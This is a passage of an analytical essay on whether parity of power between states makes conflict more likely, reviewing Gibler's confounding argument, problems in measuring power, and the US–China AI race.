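Across many samples, pairs of states with equal power tend to have somewhat more conflict. This holds in Bremer's data on all pairs, Geller's on rivals, Moul's on great powers and most of the models Ray collected. Geller's doubling is the largest clear estimate, but it applies only to rivals already in a dispute. In broader samples, whether two states are neighbours and how large they are matter more than whether they are equal. The evidence that parity is dangerous is also partly evidence that overwhelming preponderance is safe, so it leaves open what happens when one state is two or three times as powerful as the other.

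Comparisons of whole systems do not show a similar pattern. The direction of the relationship changes between centuries in Singer, Bremer and Stuckey's results and within Mansfield's curve. This does not refute the studies of pairs, because an effect on pairs can be hard to detect in a whole system. Five equal great powers form ten equal pairs. If one power becomes dominant and the other four remain equal to one another, six of the ten pairs are still equal. If equal pairs fight twice as often as unequal ones, the system with a dominant power would have only a fifth fewer wars, a difference that could easily go undetected in 30 five-year periods. Alliances could make the real difference larger or smaller.

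## Whether parity and conflict share a common cause

Pairs of states with roughly equal power tend to have somewhat more conflict than unequal pairs, but parity may not be the cause. Douglas Gibler argues in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict* (2017) that the link comes largely from how, when and where states entered the international system. If he is right, gaining or losing relative power would do little to change a state's risk of conflict.

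### How new neighbours could produce the pattern

In the Correlates of War data, a state enters the system when the project first counts it as an independent member. Gibler's argument has five steps:

1. States enter in regional clusters. Eighteen entered in 1960 alone, most of them former African colonies.
2. Neighbours that enter together tend to have similar capabilities.
3. Their borders are often unsettled, which leads to disputes.
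4. Their relative capabilities barely change afterwards, because the conditions that help or hinder one state's development affect its neighbours in much the same way.
5. Something that hardly changes cannot explain why conflict breaks out in some years and not in others.

Equality and conflict would then appear together among young neighbours even if neither caused the other.

Gibler's (2017) online appendix supports the first two steps. About 14 percent of the pairs that entered in the same year share a land border, compared with 1.4 percent of other pairs. The stronger state has on average 75 percent of the pair's capabilities in neighbouring pairs that entered in the same year, and 86 percent in pairs that are not neighbours and entered in different years. But 75 percent is a ratio of 3 to 1, so these neighbours are more equal than most pairs but do not meet the 80 percent standard for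 parity in *The War Ledger*.

For the fourth step, Gibler finds that a pair's initial distribution of capabilities predicts its later ones almost 80 percent of the time. He counts only 83 substantial changes from one year to the next. New states rarely disturb the scores of old ones, even though every CINC score is a share of the world total. When China entered the data in 1860 with 17 percent of the world's capabilities, the other states' scores moved by only 0.005 on average. Some of this stability may come from the index responding slowly to real changes in power.

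The third step has mixed support. After controlling for region and shared borders, Gibler found that pairs of states that entered the international system in the same year had about 1.8 times the odds of a dispute. *The Frequency of Wars* (Harrison and Wolf 2012) also attributes the rise in conflicts between pairs of states to the formation of new states and their capacity to fight. This fits Gibler's account, but it concerns the number of conflicts, not whether equally powerful neighbours had more of them.

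Africa fits Gibler's argument less well. It has the clearest cluster of new states, yet once he controlled for borders and entry, African pairs had no more disputes than pairs from different regions, while Asian pairs had more than four times the odds of a dispute. African governments agreed in 1964 to keep their colonial borders, which may have removed many of the quarrels his argument depends on. If so, unsettled borders may still cause disputes, but the year two states entered the international system doesn't reliably indicate whether their borders were unsettled.

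### How a correlation can arise without an effect

Gibler's main argument is about confounding, in which a third factor affects both parity and disputes. In this account, when and where states entered the international system affects both their relative power and their disputes, and neither relative power nor disputes affects the other.

In reverse causation, hostility affects relative power. For example, two states that quarrel may arm against each other until they are nearly equal in power.

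Selection occurs when power and conflict affect which pairs of states are in the data. The number of states in the system fell from 46 in 1860 to 34 in 1875, largely because Italy and Germany absorbed smaller states. Once a strong state absorbs a weak one, the data include no further years for that pair. The unequal pairs that remain are those in which the stronger state did not absorb the weaker one, so inequality can look safer than it was.

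Influential outliers require no arrow at all. An average over thousands of pairs may depend on a handful of unusual ones.

These problems need different remedies. A researcher who suspects confounding should control for the third factor by comparing only pairs that are alike in that respect. But controlling for a consequence of parity would hide part of parity's effect. A researcher cannot tell from the data alone which variables are causes and which are consequences.

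### What happens when Gibler adds controls

Gibler tested the link between parity and conflict using disputes from 1816 to 2001 and reports that each of three controls removes it. The first is for three pairs of rivals: the United States and the Soviet Union, the Soviet Union and China, and the two Koreas. The second is for pairs that include a small island state, and the third is for region and time of entry.

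His appendix repeats these tests with a measure of parity that reduces each state's strength over distance. The models cover about 650,000 dyad-years and control for alliances, democracy, shared borders and years of peace. A negative coefficient means that disputes become less likely as the stronger state's share of capabilities rises. The last two columns convert the coefficients into the difference in the odds of a dispute between a perfectly equal pair and a pair in which one state has all the capabilities.

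| Control added | Coefficient (standard error) | Odds of a dispute in the equal pair | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.304 (0.150) | 16% higher | 1% to 35% higher |
| Three rival pairs | −0.049 (0.156) | 2% higher | 12% lower to 19% higher |
| Small island states | −0.078 (0.151) | 4% higher | 10% lower to 21% higher |
| Region and same year of entry | −0.269 (0.153) | 14% higher | 2% lower to 33% higher |

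The link between parity and conflict is small to begin with. A shared border multiplies the odds of a dispute by more than twenty, while moving from one extreme of relative power to the other changes them by only 16 percent.

In this version, controlling for region and entry barely reduces the estimate, which loses statistical significance because it was only just significant before. The small reduction is a problem for Gibler, since these controls come closest to his account of how states are born. Entry in the same year is associated with both equality and disputes, but only about 750 of the 21,000 pairs fit that description, too few to explain much of a pattern among all pairs.

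Gibler's statistically insignificant results also do not prove that parity has no effect. All three ranges with controls include both zero and the original 16 percent, so the tests cannot rule out an effect as large as the one he set out to explain. To show that parity doesn't matter, he would need to name the smallest effect that would matter and get a range narrow enough to exclude it.

The result also depends on how parity is measured. When Gibler divides the weaker state's capabilities by the stronger's, the link falls just short of significance even without the extra controls. When he divides the stronger's by the weaker's, it is significant in five of six models, including those with the rival pairs and with region and entry. The coefficients in this second set are negative, so pairs with larger ratios had fewer disputes, although Gibler's appendix describes the result as showing that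 preponderance goes with conflict. This ratio can run into the thousands for the most unequal pairs, so it mainly separates those pairs from the rest. Controlling for islands removes this link as well.

Gibler also found no link between parity and conflict from 1816 to 1939, even without the extra controls. The link seems to come from the later decades, when the Cold War rivals were confronting each other and most of the small island states joined the international system. This supports his view that particular groups of state pairs produce the link.

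### Three pairs of rivals and many small islands

The odds of a dispute between the states in the three rival pairs were almost six times what their other characteristics would predict. The United States and the Soviet Union had at least 14 disputes in years when the stronger one held 54 or 55 percent of their combined capabilities. If three pairs out of 21,000 account for most of the link between parity and conflict, the link does not reflect a general tendency of equal states to have disputes.

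A power transition theorist would object that the theory is about pairs like the United States and the Soviet Union, which were the main contenders for leadership after 1945. Excluding such pairs from a test of whether parity matters leaves out cases the theory is meant to explain.

The objection is weaker against studies that claim an effect in all pairs of states, because that claim requires the effect to appear elsewhere too. The objection also does not fully defend power transition theory, which is about major war, because the two superpowers had many disputes but no war with each other.

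It is fair to examine the United States and the Soviet Union separately while leaving in less equal pairs that also had many disputes, because a pair affects an estimate most when its relative power is far from the average. On average, the stronger state held about 86 percent of a pair's capabilities. The United States and the Soviet Union were near 55 percent, so they had much more influence on the estimate than India and Pakistan, which had at least 27 disputes in years when India held between 81 and 84 percent. However, choosing outliers after seeing the data still makes it easier to find a set whose removal eliminates the result.

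The islands are a better reason for doubt, because thousands of unequal pairs that include one make preponderance look peaceful. A pair that includes an island has about 3 percent of the usual odds of a dispute. Nauru and Bolivia, for example, are extremely unequal and have never fought, but they have no border, no rivalry and no practical way to reach each other.

A defender of preponderance could reply that small islands stay out of disputes partly because they are weak, so this control removes some of the effect along with the distortion. A researcher could separate the effects of weakness and remoteness by comparing small islands with equally weak states that have powerful neighbours.

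Gibler's models also leave out size, apart from the marker for small islands. Hegre found that large states get into more conflict, and pairs that include a very large state are usually unequal, so leaving out size can make inequality look more dangerous than it is. Some of Gibler's weak results could therefore arise because omitting size hides the effect of parity, whereas the confounding he proposes would exaggerate it.

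### Rivals that become equal because they are rivals

Gibler also argues that hostility can produce equality. Suppose one state is half as strong as its neighbour on all six CINC indicators. After several disputes, it raises its military spending and troop numbers to match its neighbour's. The ratio of their CINC scores falls from 2:1 to only 1.5:1, because the other four indicators measure population and industry. A researcher who looks only at later years will see two fairly equal states with a history of disputes, although the disputes came before the states were fairly equal.

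Gibler tested this by measuring how far each pair of states had moved from its initial distribution of capabilities. When the stronger state's share had fallen by ten percentage points, the odds of a dispute were about 13 percent higher. After he controlled for rivalry, the increase dropped to about 4 percent and was no longer significant. He concludes that hostility drives the move toward parity.

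That conclusion does not follow from the control alone. Consider an invented set of equal and unequal pairs:

| | Equal pairs | Unequal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that are rivals | 20% | 10% |
| Yearly risk of a dispute between rivals | 10% | 10% |
| Yearly risk of a dispute between non-rivals | 1% | 1% |
| Overall yearly risk | 2.8% | 1.9% |

Equal pairs of states have almost one and a half times the risk of a dispute that unequal pairs have, but the difference vanishes when the researcher compares rivals with rivals and non-rivals with non-rivals. Rivalry may have come first, and the rivals then armed until they were equal, in which case equality had no effect. Or equality may have come first and made rivalry more likely, for example because neither state was strong enough to settle the quarrel. Equality would then have caused all of the extra disputes, and rivalry would be what statisticians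 call a bad control, because controlling for it hid the effect of equality.

Dates would help to distinguish these explanations. Gibler's would gain support if most pairs became rivals before their capabilities converged, and the one based on parity would if convergence came first. Controlling for rivalry is also a problem if researchers identify rivals by their repeated disputes, because the control then contains part of what the model is supposed to explain.

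Kelly Kadera's *The Power-Conflict Story* (2001) shows why neither direction may be enough. It describes rivals that build up their own power and use conflict to reduce their opponent's. Conflict also harms the state that uses it, because the opponent retaliates. According to Mitchell (2004), who reviewed the book, the model assumes that each state's power grows from within, that its rival's hostile acts reduce it, and that a more powerful state can direct more conflict at its rival. The model uses different equations depending on whether the two states are near parity, one has a decisive advantage, or one is overwhelmingly preponderant.

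Conflict can make rivals' power more unequal under such assumptions. Suppose one state starts with 100 units of power and its rival with 60. Each grows by 5 percent a year but also loses the equivalent of 4 percent of the other's power. After ten years, the stronger state has about 136 units and the weaker has 41, so the ratio has risen from 1.7 to 3.3. This process is much simpler than Kadera's but has the same two-way influence. Whether hostility leads toward parity or away from it depends on whether the rivals mainly arm themselves or mainly damage each other.

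In an earlier article with the same title, Kadera (1999) derived three types of power transition from the model. Only one resembles the transition that Organski and Kugler described, and the other two account for challengers that fail. She tested the predictions on one case of each type, using dispute data and historical analysis, and reported strong support. Three cases can show that the model is plausible but not how often each type happens. She advised rivals to react more slowly to each other and warned of danger in the period after a transition.

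If power and conflict affect each other, a model that relates this year's disputes to this year's parity mixes the two effects. Using the previous year's capabilities helps only a little, because rivals may have been arming for decades.

### Wars between equals and unequals

Gibler found no relationship between parity and war either. He credits Marc Hutchison with first pointing out to him that most wars are between unequal states or coalitions. His appendix lists the wars between states from 1816 to 2001 with each side's share of capabilities, which gives the following counts:

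| Strength of the stronger side compared with the weaker | Wars begun 1816–1945 | Wars begun 1946–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.25 times | 7 | 2 |
| 1.25 to 2 times | 8 | 3 |
| 2 to 9 times | 26 | 18 |
| More than 9 times | 15 | 14 |

Only 5 of the 37 wars after 1945 were between sides whose strength differed by a factor of two or less. They include the Iran–Iraq War of 1980 and the 1978 war between Uganda and Tanzania. In 14 of the 37, including the wars over Kuwait and Kosovo, one side was more than nine times as strong as the other. This is strong evidence against the idea that preponderance prevents war by making the weaker side give way.

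Pairs of states within 2 to 1 in power fought 5 of the 37 wars, but this does not show that equal states are as safe as unequal ones, because most pairs of states are unequal. If these pairs made up 10 percent of those that could have fought, they went to war about 40 percent more often than the rest. If they made up 20 percent, they went to war less often. The comparison depends on which pairs could plausibly have fought, and including remote island states makes equal pairs look more warlike.

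The count also gives the Football War between El Salvador and Honduras the same weight as the Second World War. And it relies on CINC scores, by which India was more than four times as strong as Pakistan in the First Kashmir War, although the two had nearly the same number of soldiers.

### Whether a constant can be a cause

Gibler's fifth step holds for the timing of conflict. If the balance of power between two states was the same in 1910, 1914 and 1920, that balance alone cannot explain why they fought in 1914.

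A balance of capabilities that rarely changes can still help explain why one pair of states fights more often than another. Distance also hardly changes, yet it helps explain why France has fought Germany more often than Nepal. In Gibler's models, the strongest predictor is a shared border, and borders change even less often than capabilities. A stable balance could also matter only when some other event starts a dispute. Two equal states might live in peace for fifty years and then fight over an assassination, where an obviously weaker state would have backed down.

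Relative power was also less stable among the states that interest power transition theorists most. Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union rose quickly enough to alarm their rivals. Most of the great powers were long established by 1900, so their wars are hard to attribute to the unsettled borders of new states. Italy and Germany, which formed through wars with their neighbours, fit Gibler's account better. His explanation therefore seems more convincing for minor states than for the disputing great powers that Moul studied.

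Power transition theorists could object that parity matters only when a state is dissatisfied, which a test of parity alone would miss. Gibler tried to address this with the alliance measure of satisfaction, treating Britain as the global leader before 1945 and the United States as the leader afterwards. Among dissatisfied pairs, the unequal ones had more disputes, the opposite of what the theory predicts, though the difference was small and uncertain.

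The journal's page for Gibler's article had no published comments in July 2025, and later work does not settle his challenge. The non-directed result in *The Balance of Power and War* could come from the factors Gibler describes, because its models do not control for entry, region or rivalry. *Power, Parity, and Place* criticizes researchers in its subtitle for forgetting that a state's strength declines with distance, but Gibler adjusted for this in his appendix and got results close to those in his article.

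### What a more convincing test would need

The ideal test would randomly change the balance of power between some pairs of states but not others. Nobody can do this, so researchers need events that change relative power for reasons unrelated to the quarrel between the two states. They could then compare each affected pair with its own past and with similar pairs whose balance did not change. Comparing a pair with itself removes the influence of anything constant, such as its region or year of entry, but not the influence of hostility that grows over time, so the change in power must still have a cause unrelated to the quarrel.

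An oil discovery can shift the balance of power between states for reasons unrelated to diplomacy, but it also makes a country more valuable to conquer, so more conflict afterwards might have nothing to do with parity. The collapse of the Soviet Union weakened many Soviet allies through no act of their neighbours, but it also changed trade, ideology and the chance that outside powers would intervene.

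Any such event also combines parity with a change in power, and a rapid change can cause a preventive war by itself. A researcher could partly separate the two effects by comparing shifts toward equality with shifts of the same size away from it. Both kinds of shift should be dangerous if the speed of change causes war, but only shifts toward equality should be dangerous if parity does. In that case, the danger should also continue after the balance settles.

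The controls would have to describe the pair before the shift, including its borders, its size and any existing rivalry. They should exclude alliances, arms purchases and rivalries that began afterwards, because the shift may have caused them.

Gibler's finding that capabilities rarely change makes this kind of test difficult. Suppose all 83 substantial changes moved a pair toward parity for reasons unrelated to hostility, and a researcher followed each pair for ten years. If each pair had a 1 percent risk of a dispute per year and parity had no effect, there would be about 8 disputes. If parity raised that risk by 16 percent, there would be between 9 and 10. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, and an effect on wars would be even harder to detect because wars are far rarer than disputes.

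## Whether power is measured well enough to tell

A small effect of parity is hard to detect even with accurate data. Most studies of parity rely on CINC scores, which may put many pairs of states in the wrong group. Morgenthau listed nine components of national power, including morale and the quality of a country's diplomacy and government. *The Balance of Power and War* notes that scholars of conflict tend to ignore such components because they are hard to quantify. Whether these omissions matter for the debate about parity depends on what kind of errors they cause.

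### How errors change the result

Errors that have nothing to do with conflict usually make a real effect look smaller. Take 10,000 pairs of states, of which 1,000 are truly equal. Equal pairs have a 4 percent risk of a dispute each year and unequal pairs have a 2 percent risk, so parity doubles the danger. Now suppose that the index puts 10 percent of each group in the wrong category:

| | Truly equal pairs | Truly unequal pairs | Expected disputes | Yearly risk |
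|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as equal | 900 | 900 | 54 | 3.0% |
| Recorded as unequal | 100 | 8,100 | 166 | 2.0% |

If parity doubles the risk of conflict, misclassifying a small share of pairs can make the increase look like only about 50 percent. Unequal pairs are so common that even a low error rate makes them half of the group labeled "equal". With an error rate of 20 percent, the apparent increase falls to about 25 percent.

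A weak correlation between parity and conflict could therefore reflect either a strong effect and a poor measure of power or a weak effect and a good measure, so noise alone is no reason to assume that parity matters more than the studies suggest.

Measurement errors that correlate with size or geography can make parity appear to affect conflict when it does not. Hegre found that large states get into more conflict. Suppose that parity has no effect, but that pairs including a very large state have a 3 percent yearly risk of a dispute and other pairs have a 1 percent risk. Suppose also that each group has 1,000 equal pairs and 1,000 unequal pairs. If the index overrates the power of very large states, it might misclassify 400 of the equal pairs in the first group as unequal. The pairs recorded as equal would then have a risk of 1.75 percent, against 2.17 percent for those recorded as unequal,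 and a researcher would conclude that parity makes disputes less likely.

Controlling for size would remove the false effect in this example, but in practice a researcher has to know which characteristic the errors follow before choosing the control.

### Predicting who prevails

If power means the chance of winning, a measure of power should help predict who wins. The capability ratio barely helps predict who wins militarized disputes, and Carroll and Kenkel built their Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score to make better predictions from the same underlying data.

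Part of the ratio's weakness comes from the way the CINC formula combines its six indicators. Consider two states with these shares of the world total:

| Indicator | State X | State Y |
|---|---|---|
| Military expenditure | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Military personnel | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Iron and steel production | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Energy consumption | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Total population | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Urban population | 0.10 | 0.01 |
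| CINC score | 0.04 | 0.04 |

States X and Y have identical scores, but most people would expect Y to win a war that started next month. In a war that lasted ten years, X's population might matter more. The formula gives every indicator the same weight in every contest, whether in 1850 or 2000.

Carroll and Kenkel instead use past disputes to determine how much each indicator matters. *Replication Data for: Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, the archive for their article, describes the method. They first filled gaps in the data by multiple imputation, which produces several plausible versions of each missing value so that no single guess is treated as fact. They then trained an ensemble, a combination of several machine learning models, on the completed data to predict a dispute's outcome from the separate indicators for both states. Researchers can apply the ensemble to any pair of states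 with the necessary data, including pairs that never had a dispute.

The DOE score predicted dispute outcomes an order of magnitude better than the capability ratio, but the ratio predicted them so poorly that the DOE score may still leave many outcomes unexplained.

A flexible model can also fit the data used to estimate it too closely, so testing it on other data is fairer. Carroll and Kenkel repeated 18 earlier studies that used relative power as a control variable, replacing the standard measure with the DOE score. This usually improved the fit both to the data used for estimation and to data held back from it. The studies cover subjects as varied as trade, boundary agreements and domestic politics. A poor measure of power can therefore affect research that is not about power, because controlling for a badly measured variable removes only part of that variable's influence.

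Predicting who wins disputes is a hard test for any measure of power, though, because states choose which disputes to enter. For example, a strong state and a weak one might have 100 quarrels. In 80 of them, the strong state would have a 95 percent chance of winning, so the weak state gives way. In the other 20, the weak state has some advantage that the index misses, such as good generals or mountains, and its chance is 50 percent. Only these 20 become disputes. A researcher will find that the strong state wins half of them and may conclude that resources do not matter, although it would have won 86 percent if all 100 had become disputes.

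The DOE score has a similar problem. It is based on disputes that took place, so it may underrate strong states in pairs where the weaker side always gives way. A researcher studying why those pairs stayed at peace would then be using the wrong odds.

The older approach looks better when applied to wars. *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013) compared wealth, democracy and military capability as explanations for victory in wars between states. Relative military capability was the most powerful and consistent predictor. The two findings are compatible, since a state may commit a few ships to a dispute but most of its army to a war. The best of three predictors may also not be very accurate. There are so few wars that the study's result on whether democracies tend to win depended on whether Israel counted as a Western democracy.

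The choice of power measure probably matters more for parity than for many other questions. *The Balance of Power and War* points out that the main measures are strongly correlated with one another and concludes that choosing one over another is unlikely to make a massive difference. But if two measures differ by a factor of 1.5, both will show a pair at 30 to 1 as unequal, while only one may show a pair at 1.2 to 1 as equal. Most pairs of states are very unequal, so two measures can be strongly correlated across all pairs and still often give different results for the few that are close.

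### Power and benefits measured again

In *War, Power, and Bargaining* (2008), William Reed, David Clark, Timothy Nordstrom and Wonjae Hwang tested Powell's bargaining claim about the mismatch between power and benefits. When Carroll and Kenkel repeated the analysis with DOE scores, they found, contrary to the original conclusions, that conflict was always most likely when the state with the smaller benefits had a preponderance of power.

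Powell's theory predicts the new result. In the version of his model with costs spread evenly from 0 to 1, suppose one state holds 30 percent of the benefits. The risk of war is zero if that state's chance of winning is also 30 percent, 16 percent if its chance is 50 percent, and 25 percent once its chance reaches 80 percent. If the other state is dominant instead, the risk never exceeds 21 percent, because the dominant state already has most of what it could win.

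Preponderance is therefore safer when the stronger state is satisfied. The ratio of the stronger state's capabilities to the weaker's does not show which state is dissatisfied, yet many of the studies that found unequal pairs of states to be peaceful used a ratio of this kind.

The DOE score also suits Powell's theory better than the CINC ratio does, because the theory compares benefits with the chance of winning, which the DOE score estimates more directly than shares of steel and population do. The replication is therefore a fairer test than the original. But the comparison reversed when the measure of power changed, which shows how fragile these results are, and the DOE score does not solve the problem of measuring benefits.

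Power is easier to measure in research on civil conflict because outsiders can often see whether an ethnic group has a place in government. In *Power Mismatch and Civil Conflict*, Ogliari, Morelli and Hong (2023) used machine learning to estimate ethnic groups' military power from the groups' characteristics and the outcomes of civil conflicts in Africa and the Middle East. They compared these estimates with existing indicators of each group's political power and found that the imbalance between the two was crucial for understanding whether a group engages in conflict.

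This supports the theory of Herrera and colleagues, who also distinguish military from political power, though Morelli worked on both projects. It is weaker evidence about states, because an ethnic group competes for a share of one government, while two states may have no common institution in which to measure their shares.

### Strength at a distance

CINC scores measure what a state has at home, but armies lose strength as they travel. They need fuel, food and ships, and they must leave troops behind to guard their supply lines. In *Conflict and Defense* (1962), the economist Kenneth Boulding called this decline the loss-of-strength gradient.

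Suppose that every 1,000 kilometres costs a state 20 percent of its remaining strength. Two states are 3,000 kilometres apart, so an army that crosses the whole distance arrives with 51 percent of what it had. The table compares an equal pair with a pair in which A is twice as strong as B:

| Strength at home | Fighting at A's border | Fighting halfway | Fighting at B's border |
|---|---|---|---|
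| A 100, B 100 | A 100, B 51 | A 72, B 72 | A 51, B 100 |
| A 200, B 100 | A 200, B 51 | A 143, B 72 | A 102, B 100 |

The two equal states are each the weaker side at the other's border. Each has good reason not to attack because it would be outmatched there, not because the outcome would be uncertain. A study based on CINC scores would still count their peace as evidence that parity makes conflict less likely.

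The second pair shows the opposite error. The states look unequal, but they are almost exactly equal at B's border, where A would have to fight if it attacked. If they go to war, the data will show a war under preponderance.

Most studies control for distance or shared borders. This accounts for distant states having fewer disputes in general, but it does not adjust the power ratio for the strength a state loses when it fights far from home, which can reduce a 2-to-1 advantage to near-equality. A better measure would adjust each state's strength for distance before comparing the two, with a separate comparison for each place where they might fight.

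The rate of loss also changes over time. Railways and better ships might cut it from 20 to 5 percent per 1,000 kilometres. Each of the equal states could then reach the other's border with 86 percent of its strength, and the defender's advantage would shrink from about 2 to 1 to less than 1.2 to 1. Two states could move toward parity in this sense without any change in their CINC scores. Overseas bases have a similar effect because they shorten the distance over which forces lose strength. A single formula applied to two centuries will miss some of these changes.

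*Power, Parity, and Place* (April 2026) argues that leaving out the gradient makes researchers miss the relationship between relative power and conflict. Including it may not reveal a large effect, though, since Gibler found only a small one with his distance-adjusted measure. A different adjustment might reveal a larger effect, particularly if it allowed for changes in transport.

Distance helps explain some victories by weaker states, but not all. Steinback and Childs (2023), in *The Deficiency of Disparity*, examine the Russo-Japanese War, the recent war in Afghanistan and the war in Ukraine as cases where outmatched powers won or forced a stalemate. They attribute these outcomes to power projection, military doctrine, geopolitical constraints and readiness.

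Russia had to supply its army in Manchuria by a railway thousands of kilometres long, while Japan fought much closer to home, which fits the gradient well. Ukraine borders Russia, so doctrine and readiness probably explain more there than distance does. These three wars show that errors in measured power can be large enough to matter in major wars. They were chosen because the weaker side did well, so they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

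### Gross and net resources

Michael Beckley argued in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that the usual indicators mismeasure power even among states, because they count a country's resources without deducting its costs. A government has to feed, police and protect its people before it can use what is left against a rival. A populous, poor country may therefore have a huge economy and army but little to spare. CINC scores overstate such a country's power further by counting every additional person as an asset.

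Net resources are hard to measure, so Beckley used gross domestic product (GDP) multiplied by GDP per person as a simple substitute. GDP reflects the size of the economy, and GDP per person reflects its efficiency. He found that this measure predicted the outcomes of wars and disputes involving great powers better than gross indicators did.

Nineteenth-century Britain and China show the difference. By the economist Angus Maddison's estimates, China's gross output was almost twice Britain's in 1870, but Britain's output per person was about six times China's. This put Britain ahead by about 3 to 1 on Beckley's measure. Britain had defeated China in two wars by 1870.

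The example only partly supports the net measure. Maddison's estimates still put China ahead on both measures in 1820, less than twenty years before the first of those wars began. Britain's navy, which could attack the Chinese coast and rivers, probably mattered more at that point than average income.

Another way to deduct costs is surplus domestic product, which Anders, Fariss and Markowitz proposed in 2020. According to *The Balance of Power and War*, it subtracts from GDP the minimum spending needed to keep the population alive. Two invented countries with equal GDPs show how much the choice matters:

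| | Country X | Country Y | Ratio of X to Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Output per person | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| GDP | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| GDP × GDP per person | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Surplus, if subsistence costs 0.8 per person | 920 | 200 | 4.6 |
| Surplus, if subsistence costs 0.5 per person | 950 | 500 | 1.9 |

The same two countries are equal by gross output, within 2 to 1 by one version of the surplus, and different by a factor of ten by Beckley's product. The product has no natural unit, so a ratio of 10 does not mean that the stronger country could field ten times the force. This makes the product better for ranking countries than for deciding whether two are at parity.

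The choice of measure also affects which states a power transition theorist should worry about. By CINC scores, China had overtaken the United States by 2012, which would put the most dangerous period in the past or the present. If China was dissatisfied, the absence of a war between them then counts against power transition theory. But by GDP multiplied by GDP per person, the United States was still several times as strong in 2012, so the two countries had not come close enough to parity to test the theory.

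## Arguments for balance and for a clear leader in AI

The United States and China are at parity in AI by some measures, but the United States is far ahead by others. AI rivalry is too recent to have a long historical record, so the debate about whether parity or a clear lead is safer relies on theory and on analogies, mostly with nuclear weapons.

### How far Chinese models trail American ones

American models lead Chinese ones by a wide margin in the newest figures, from November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the leading American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, and the leading Chinese model scored 47. The research organization Epoch AI put another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Hardware reports that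 the gap could grow to nine months because Chinese developers are losing access to American chips and find it harder to train their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation).

In early October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) had reported the opposite trend. Bloomberg Intelligence found that the top Chinese models were only 3 percent behind US models on LiveBench, a benchmark of questions, puzzles and tasks. The gap had been about 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year.

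New American models explain part of the difference between the two reports, but the benchmarks also measure different things. Comparing countries by computing power gives yet another result. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* reports each country's share of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the linked chips that train and run AI models.

| Measure | United States | China | China relative to the United States |
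|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, October 2026 | 83.4 | 81.1 | 97% |
| Artificial Analysis index, November 2026 | 65 | 47 | 72% |
| Share of GPU cluster performance, May 2025 | 75% | 15% | 20% |

By the 80 percent standard that Organski and Kugler applied to national output, the two countries are equal on LiveBench and unequal on the other two measures. The standard suits computing power better than test scores, because a model with 97 percent of another's score doesn't have 97 percent of its ability. The Chinese model fell 18.9 points short of a perfect LiveBench score and the American one 16.6, so the Chinese model's shortfall was about 14 percent larger.

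A small difference in scores can mean a long delay if scores near the top rise slowly. Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index as saying that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with an American lead of 2.7 percent in March. A month later, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

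The gap also depends on the task. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American government institutes, found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 performed significantly worse than the newest frontier models on preliminary cyber tests.

Measuring a gap in months also requires a choice of method, because companies release models at intervals. Suppose the leader's models score 50 in January, 60 in May and 70 in September, and a follower's model scores 56 in September. The follower is eight months behind if it is matched to the leader's January model, but only four if it is matched to the May model. The commentator scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that matching to the earlier model overstates the gap and matching to the later one understates it. Fitting a line through the leader's scores avoids this problem, and in this example gives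 a gap of between five and six months.

Epoch AI reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. The gap in late 2026 is typical by that standard. Epoch AI also reports that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Many Chinese models are open-weight, but the four-month figure compares open models with closed ones regardless of country.

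### Whether near-parity leads to agreements

*Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer*, a 2026 Institute for Security Studies commentary by African Futures and Innovation, treats a seven-month gap as parity and presents that parity as beneficial. It argues that global AI rules will not work without both superpowers, and that parity is "likely a prerequisite" for progress. It cites nuclear weapons as the precedent. The United States used them when no other country had any. After the Soviet Union caught up, mutual deterrence prevented their use, and the two countries built a system of treaties and inspections to stop the weapons from spreading.

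The dates only partly support this argument. The United States still had far more warheads than the Soviet Union during the Cuban Missile Crisis and when the two countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. That treaty mainly restrained other states. The superpowers first agreed to limit their own long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up in missile numbers. Parity may therefore matter more for limiting the leading powers than for keeping a technology away from others. In AI, a limit on training frontier models might require parity even if an agreement to keep dangerous models from terrorists does not.

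In Powell's bargaining model, two unequal states have as much room for a deal as two equal ones. A trailing state has reason to reject equal limits that would keep it in second place, but the leader could offer something in return, such as access to chips. A deal would therefore not require parity, though parity would simplify the terms because both sides could accept the same limit. It would help only if both governments believed they were equal, and each could cite a different published measure to support a different view.

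### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for a clear American lead in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that a lead of a year or more over China would let American developers slow down for safety at the most dangerous stage without falling behind.

Suppose the leader is eight months ahead and needs six months to make its next system safe. It can pause for that long and still be two months ahead. If its lead were only two months, the same pause would put it four months behind.

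This argument assumes that the leader would use its lead for safety work rather than try to extend it, and that the lead is secure. In a 2025 paper for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the policy researcher Miles Brundage cites an assessment that frontier companies are years away from reliable protection against theft by sophisticated states. If a rival steals a model as soon as the leader finishes it, much of the lead is gone. The rival would still need chips to run the model, so the American advantage in computing power may last longer than the advantage in models.

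A single company would also find it difficult to use its country's lead to pause. If a second American company is two months behind the leading one, the leader cannot pause for six months without losing its place at home, however far behind China is. The American companies would have to pause together, or their government would have to make them.

### Whether a decisive lead invites attack

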